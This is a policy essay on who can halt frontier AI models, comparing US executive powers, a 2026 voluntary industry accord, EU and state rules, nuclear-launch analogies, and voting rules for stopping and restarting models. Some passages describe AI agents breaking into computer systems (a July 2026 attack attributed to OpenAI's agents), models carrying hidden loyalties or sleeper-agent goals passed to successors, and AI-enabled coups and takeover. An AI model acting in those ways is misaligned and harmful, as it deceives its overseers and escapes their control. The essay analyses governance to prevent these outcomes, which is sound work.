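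This is the clearest American case of a government restricting a frontier model, and it shows that one official can do so quickly. But outsiders cannot tell whether the facts justified the controls, because nobody has published the evidence. Lutnick imposed them and also decided when to lift them, after the company made concessions. He might have been right about the danger, but a commerce secretary who wanted to punish a company or help its rival could have used the same procedure.

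Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that no law limits such sanctions to dangerous uses of AI, so a future administration could use them against a company whose models it considered biased. The libertarian Cato usually opposes regulation and the Center for American Progress usually favours it, but both object to how the administration has used its power. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) noted that the administration had still not released its framework for AI models or made clear which models it covered.

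### The president as the only guardrail

Trump has argued for a single executive more bluntly than Hamilton did. In September 2026, Axios reported, he rejected new guardrails on AI and said the only guardrail it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

The June letter gives this claim some support. One official restricted two models within days, while Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law in the years since ChatGPT appeared. Unlike a company's chief executive, a president can also see secret intelligence and answers to voters. Hamilton likewise thought a single executive would act faster and be easier to blame.

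But the claim is about the qualities of one person, and the rules will still apply when somebody else holds the office. Hamilton wanted the public to be able to watch and replace presidents partly because he did not expect them all to be wise. It is hard for the public to watch a president if nobody has to give the president evidence, or if the president does not have to publish any.

The drastic step here is a halt, so letting several authorities order one also makes it less likely that a necessary halt is missed. Suppose a president who alone can order a halt wrongly refuses 30% of the time. If a regulator and the company's board could each order one too, with the same error rate and independent judgement, all three would wrongly refuse only 2.7% of the time. There would be more needless halts, but they are usually easy to reverse. Giving the power only to the president removes this protection,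 which is a particular problem if the president dislikes halts. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report, says that Trump does not share the fear of losing control of AI and insists that nobody can put the brakes on it.

Even a strong president needs to know that something is wrong before acting. Nobody in the White House could have ordered a halt during the Hugging Face attack, because even OpenAI did not yet know its agents were responsible.

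### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks after that statement, Trump signed an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI under which the companies mostly check themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

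The companies did not set dates until 3 December, when they met administration officials. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

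As described, the accord gives nobody outside a company the power to halt a model. An auditor who found a serious problem could tell the board committee, but would then depend on directors who may be reluctant to confront their chief executive. The accord could still help by creating evidence that a regulator, a court or a president could act on. How much it helps depends on whether, and how soon, auditors must report dangers to the government.

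### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its three vice chairs are Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the other members. It lists former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Sacks as outside advisers. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

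Clayton said the Force would report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by around 1 February 2027. It will also examine how the government handles disclosures of security breaches and recommend how agencies can respond better under their existing powers. So the Force has no new legal power to halt a model, and could not get any without Congress. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure companies and AI developers, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

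Like Kennedy's ExComm, the Force can advise the president but cannot overrule him. It might improve his decisions by bringing together people who know about intelligence, defence, finance and consumer protection. But he can fire most of its members, and their instructions already lean against regulation, since they must prevent "overregulation" while planning for threats from AI. Clayton has rejected Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown and told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." A president who relied on this group might hear less about the case for a halt than one whose advisers were divided.

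Some members have powers of their own. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has reached settlements that made companies delete models built from illegally collected data. Such cases punish past conduct and take too long to stop an attack in progress. On 5 November, the Justice Department added a task force that will work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, so the task force is not mainly for models that escape their developers.

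### Europe, the states and China

The EU's AI Act has given the European Commission enforcement powers over the makers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and ask a company to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can ask the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger.

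The European Commission is much closer to joint authority than any arrangement in Washington. Its 27 commissioners formally decide together, by majority if necessary, although the Commission's AI Office does most of the work. The Commission must be able to support its decisions with evidence because companies can challenge them in the EU's courts. That makes an arbitrary order less likely than in the United States, but collecting documents and running tests could take weeks or months. The Commission's powers mainly concern models on the European market, so it would have difficulty stopping a training run in California or a test of an unreleased model like the ones behind the July attack.

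New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It relies on these disclosures and on fines sought by the state's attorney general, rather than on orders to shut models down. A 72-hour deadline would not have led to faster disclosure in July, because OpenAI publicly disclosed what its agents had done a day after discovering it. The law might still have made staff take the earlier warnings more seriously.

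The Illinois law that Slaughter and May lists covers AI in recruitment, so it offers no way to stop a runaway model. In December 2025 Trump ordered agencies to look for ways to challenge state AI laws, but specialists at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the order's effects would depend largely on court cases that could last years.

On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an American model broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing suspected a deliberate attack, but neither government could use it to halt the other's models.

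The table compares these arrangements. The speeds are rough estimates, because most of the powers have never been used against a frontier model.

| Arrangement | Who decides | How fast | On what evidence | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | The commerce secretary, under the president | At once | Whatever the department finds, with no need to publish it | The department or the president; courts have limited powers of review |
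| Defense Production Act | The president or an agency acting for him | Days | A finding that the order serves national defence | The president or the courts; Congress can let the act lapse |
| Economic emergency powers | The president, after declaring an emergency | Hours to days | A threat that comes largely from abroad | The president, the courts, or Congress if it can overcome a veto |
| Communications Act | The president, after proclaiming a war or emergency | Hours to days | The president's judgement that security requires it | The same as for economic emergency powers |
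| European Commission | The commissioners, through the AI Office | Weeks or months | Company documents, tests and scientists' alerts | The Commission or the EU's courts |
| New York | The attorney general, who can seek fines but not simply order a halt | 72 hours for a report, much longer for a fine | Companies' reports and the state's own inquiries | State courts |
| Illinois recruitment law | State officials and courts | Months | Complaints about employers | Higher courts |
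| US–China channel | Each government, for its own companies only | Possibly minutes, once someone knows of an incident | What the other side chooses to share | Each government, for its own decisions |

The channel between Washington and Beijing can carry a warning only after somebody has noticed the problem and told the government. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company in July, American officials who received a call from Beijing that week could truthfully have said they knew nothing about it, but Chinese officials might not have believed them.

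## How far the nuclear comparison holds for advanced AI

Satellites detect a missile launch almost at once, but nothing similar warned Washington about OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Differences like this limit how far nuclear history applies to AI. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, likens AI to nuclear technology because a failure of either could do irreversible harm worldwide, but adds that AI spreads much faster and has far lower barriers to entry.

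The table compares the decision to launch nuclear weapons with the decision to keep a powerful AI model running or halt it.

| | Nuclear launch | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can cause the harm | Nine states | A few leading companies now, and more developers as methods spread |
| Whether the step is reversible | Nobody can recall a missile | A halted run can usually resume, but nobody can recall published weights |
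| Time to decide | Under ten minutes for a president warned of an attack | Minutes during an attack by AI agents, but days or weeks for most decisions |
| Evidence | Satellites and radars that check each other | Tests and monitors, mostly run by the developer |
| People who must cooperate | Commanders and crews | Engineers and data-centre staff, unless AI replaces them |
| Physical control | Rare materials and guarded warheads | Good control of chips, poor control of copied models |

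### Steps that nobody can reverse

A president cannot recall missiles launched by mistake, but a company that halts a training run by mistake can usually resume it from a saved copy. In AI, the irreversible step is more often releasing a model. Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, but they leaked a week later, as Seger, Ovadya and colleagues recount in *Democratising AI* (2023). Google's researchers withheld the code for a method of copying artistic styles, but one person reproduced it within 11 days.

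Publishing a model's weights is the closest thing in AI to a launch, because it can't be undone. Halting a training run is more like holding fire during a missile warning, since the run can be resumed later. By the same reasoning, anyone who wants several people to agree before a launch should want the same before a release, and should want halting to be easy.

Halting a model becomes more harmful once people depend on it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of a system that monitors hospital reports and wastewater for signs of an outbreak, and that people could come to rely on alone. Switching it back on would not undo an outbreak that spread while it was off.

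Some losses could also become permanent without any single act comparable to a nuclear launch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how people might delegate more and more decisions to AI until they had no realistic way to take them back. There would be no clear warning, so neither a quick president nor a careful committee would have an obvious moment to step in.

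Most decisions about AI leave far more time than a missile warning does, as OpenAI's decisions did in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. But agents already attacking a computer system can do damage within minutes, and Makrehchi argues that governance must operate at "software speed", which may be too fast for treaties. The need for speed is a reason to let one person stop a model alone, but a much weaker reason to let one person restart it, because a model that is switched off does no damage while people deliberate.

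### Developers, chips and evidence

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI is structurally harder to coordinate than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, because companies, universities, governments and open-source communities all develop it and their number is growing. This applies less to the most capable models, which only a few companies can build. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes from existing trends that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. If so, even a halt by every American company would stop the frontier advancing for only about seven months unless Chinese companies halted too.

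Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials, while anyone can copy an AI model once its weights are public. But training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that such a centre is easy to detect, its capacity is easy to measure, and a few firms dominate several steps in making the chips. A government can therefore control who trains a large model much better than who uses a copy of one. This control weakens over time because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Partly for this reason, Finke expects AI to keep improving even under a cap on the computing power used in training.

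The evidence is also usually worse than in a missile warning. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting" and that assessments of its capabilities are frequently wrong. If a company halts a model and nothing bad happens, nobody may ever learn whether the model was dangerous. Critics can call the halt needless, and the person who ordered it may be unable to prove them wrong.

### The case for a single authority

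When several developers can each cause a catastrophe, restraint by one of them achieves little. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing one in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 4.9%, and it falls only to 3.9% if one developer stops. That developer bears all the losses from stopping, while about four-fifths of the risk remains. An authority that could stop all five could remove the whole risk. A single project that replaced all five would be slightly safer than the five together, even if it were four times as likely as any one of them to cause a catastrophe.

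*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who saw a 14–17% chance of catastrophic outcomes from competitive dynamics and governance failure if nothing changes. Those figures are opinions, but OpenAI's complaint about pausing unilaterally suggests that the problem behind them is real, and a coordinated pause would remove much of it.

Some proposals would put all frontier AI development into one project. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as a capable person. The program was meant to win a race, and a project with that aim might ignore warnings just as a company would.

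*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) asks how the American government could make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it should build one. The plan would keep AI development in one place but divide the power to make decisions about it. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal power to approve or reject the training of new models, and the board's decisions would bind the project. Staff would have to make a positive case that a model was safe before moving to the next stage, and both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

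She also wants dangerous findings to reach the leadership quickly, and suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system might have helped inside OpenAI before the July attack.

Other proposals involve more than one country. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours a worldwide halt to dangerous AI work, enforced through an "off switch". It mentions a joint scientific project, like the European physics laboratory CERN, as one possible way to continue AI development after a halt, but leaves the question open. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between companies and allied governments under American leadership. This would include more countries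 than a national project but leave out China, the rival that American officials worry about most.

### One judgement for everyone

If a sole developer relied on a flawed safety test, no other developer would be using a different test that might reveal the flaw. It would also have no rivals to learn from, whereas Anthropic was able to learn from OpenAI's disclosure in 2026.

This argument for keeping several developers works best while failures are small, because other developers can learn from a failure that harms only one company's customers. Once any developer's failure could be catastrophic, having five developers with different safety methods means that a failure of any one of the five methods could cause a catastrophe. Several developers could therefore be safer than one while AI is fairly weak but more dangerous once it is strong, and nobody knows in advance when that change will come.

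A national project could also frighten other countries. Belfield warns that they might expect the country running it to use advanced AI against their security and sovereignty. Rendall and colleagues describe a fear that AI could locate missile submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence, either of which would threaten a country's ability to retaliate after an attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if they used superintelligence. But a leader who believed, even wrongly, that their submarines were vulnerable would have more reason to launch on an uncertain warning, so a race to centralise AI could make a mistaken nuclear launch more likely.

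Control of advanced AI might also become permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider an extreme case in which almost all global power ends up with one country, company or even person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that abolishing slavery and winning votes for women both required shifting existing power structures. A ruler with automated surveillance and enforcement might be able to block every such movement. A bad president can do great damage in four years, but voters can then elect someone else, which they could not do under an entrenched ruler.

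### How AI could replace the people who refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how one person might gain that kind of power. Today even a dictator relies on soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. They are a check on the leader because they can refuse, as American officers are supposed to refuse an unlawful launch order. If AI systems could do the same work and obeyed only the leader, that check would disappear. Strikes and civil disobedience would also be much less effective, because AI could do the strikers' jobs.

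Suppose a plotter needs ten unit commanders to carry out a coup, and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing. All ten will go along only about once in a thousand attempts. If obedient machines replace nine of the commanders, the plotter needs only the tenth, and the chance of success rises to 50%. Real commanders influence one another, so the true numbers would differ. But automation could make a coup far more likely even if the remaining people were no more willing to take part.

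The leader might not need to give the machines openly disloyal orders. Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties, in which AI systems appear to serve the law while serving one person. Such systems could pass the loyalty on if they helped to design their successors, until it reached military systems. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, but nobody has shown a secret loyalty spreading through several generations. A third danger is that a few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup or hack into military robots.

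To show how these dangers could combine, they imagine an American government project that centralises frontier AI in 2030. Its head gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and has them build a hidden loyalty into everything they design. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, military robots surround the White House. The scenario assumes that AI surpasses top experts in fields such as weapons development and hacking, and that the military fails to find the hidden loyalty. It describes what could happen and is not a forecast, but it shows a weakness of any single project, since there may be no outsider capable enough to inspect it.

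Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and monitoring their actions. They accept that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards, though a company's leader would find some, like government oversight, harder to remove alone. That oversight offers less protection if the plotter runs the government.

Another answer is to build AI systems that can refuse orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* asks whether AI weapons could permit the kind of disobedience people are capable of. One reader of the coup report suggested that companies never produce a version of a model that obeys every instruction. Another objected that if developers gave a very powerful model the wrong values, people might be unable to correct it. Training a model to refuse clearly unlawful orders is less ambitious than giving it a complete set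 of values, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as unlawful.

Other replies question whether preventing coups should have priority. If rule by a human usurper were only a tenth as bad as rule by AI, a coup that prevented an AI takeover would be the lesser evil whenever the chance of that takeover exceeded 10%. This argument is weak because it assumes that a coup would prevent an AI takeover. As one answer in the discussion points out, plotters would have to trust AI with enormous power, and could not easily use people to supervise it because most people would oppose the plan. A coup attempt could therefore make an AI takeover easier. Davidson and colleagues also doubt that human rule would be so much better, since one person ruling the world might be even worse than AI ruling it.

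Fear of a coup can also lead people to concentrate power. A commenter on the report warned that leaders might respond by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies, or by racing faster against China. They could describe this as protection against tyranny, much as governments use real emergencies to justify powers they already wanted.

*The coup that arrived early* overstates the case in claiming that the coup report's warning came true when Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it. Exclusive access is one of the dangers Davidson and colleagues describe, but it does not show that the model was loyal to Anthropic's leaders or that they could replace anyone's soldiers. Publishing the model's weights would have given criminals the same hacking ability. Joint authority over AI does not require giving everyone a copy. Seger and colleagues point out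 that a public with a real say over AI might itself vote to restrict a dangerous model.

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* predicts that rivals will soon match such abilities, and that open models eventually will too. That would reduce the danger of a single company controlling them, but it would also let smaller groups disrupt important digital infrastructure, and some kinds of coup would then need fewer people.

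### Separate rules for stopping and restarting

A company or a government can require more people to start a model than to stop it. Suppose any one of three people may stop a run, but all three must agree to restart it. If each person errs independently 10% of the time, as assumed earlier, a dangerous run continues only 0.1% of the time, but the three stop a safe run 27.1% of the time.

The restart rule determines how long a needless stop lasts and how well a justified stop holds. The table shows the results after the same people review a stopped run once, assuming they judge it afresh.

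| Who may stop, and who may restart | Dangerous run still going | Safe run still stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides both | 19% | 1% |
| Any one of three may stop, any one may restart | 27.2% | 0.03% |
| A majority of three decides both | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Any one may stop, a majority may restart | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Any one may stop, all three must agree to restart | 0.2% | 7.3% |

If any one person could also restart the model, the protection would largely disappear, because the most optimistic of the three would decide. Letting a majority restart it would leave far fewer safe runs stopped than requiring all three, but would make a mistaken restart about 28 times as likely. Requiring all three makes sense when a dangerous model could do irreversible harm, but a majority is probably enough when the model's failures would be small.

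These figures again assume independent errors, so at least one of the three should have a separate way to examine the model.

Repeated requests can weaken even the stricter rule. If a developer could ask for a fresh decision every week for a year, the chance that all three would approve a dangerous model at least once would be about 5%. A developer should therefore have to bring new evidence before asking again. New evidence also helps safe models get approved, because a doubter who sees the same evidence every week has little reason to change his mind. If better tests cut each person's error rate to 2%, all three would approve a safe restart 94% of the time and a dangerous one less than once in 100,000 requests.

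### Needless stops, pressure and rivals

Needless stops would be common under the stricter rule. A developer whose models were all safe would have a 96% chance of at least one needless stop in a year with ten reviews. If the three people met again each week and judged afresh, the stops would last nearly four weeks a year on average. That is about an eighth of a seven-month lead over another country, but more than a quarter of a three-month lead over another company. A company in a close race would therefore have a strong reason to weaken the rule or replace the person who used it most.

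Pressure of that kind can do more damage than honest error. Suppose each of the three still recognises danger 90% of the time but, for fear of losing a job or angering colleagues, speaks up about it only half the time. Each would then fail to stop a dangerous run 55% of the time, and all three would fail 16.6% of the time. One person who misses danger 10% of the time but always speaks up would fail less often.

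Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a formal channel for dissent, in which a representative can argue a worried employee's case while keeping the employee anonymous. The channel would have to resolve the complaint, not just record it. She also wants legal protection for staff who reasonably believe that disclosing a problem would make a catastrophe less likely. These measures would help technical staff most. They would do less for a board member or regulator whose identity is already public, and who might need a fixed term that the developer could not cut short.

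Neither courage nor good rules inside one company will stop its rivals. Finke describes proposals for countries to hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. With many key-holders, needless stops would be a serious problem. If China and NATO's 32 members each held a key, and each independently withheld it by mistake 10% of the time, safe training would be stopped 97% of the time. Even a 1% error rate would stop it 28% of the time. A workable system would probably need only a few keys, or a rule that development stops only when two or three countries object.

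The infrastructure for sharing keys in this way does not exist, so Finke assumes a treaty in which countries comply mainly to protect their reputations. That makes it hard to agree on when to restart. Finke looked at earlier treaties on weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none had specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mostly covered what happens when one country wants to leave. A withdrawal clause in an AI treaty would let each country restart development without anyone else's consent. If ten countries each had an independent 5% chance of leaving by mistake in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%.

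Removing the withdrawal clause would not solve this, because governments might refuse to sign or might break the treaty later. Finke recommends limiting AI for a fixed period while a new international organisation is set up. At the end of that period, the organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. Countries could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. The conditions would need careful wording, because companies with money at stake would try to meet them on paper without reducing the risk, and others might try to keep the limits after AI had become safe.

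Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which gives a treaty a better chance than American talk of a race suggests. But a country outside the treaty might try to catch up. Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Members could then resume development before an outsider that had just begun building overtook them. If construction became faster, the notice period would have to be shorter, leaving less time to persuade a withdrawing member to stay.
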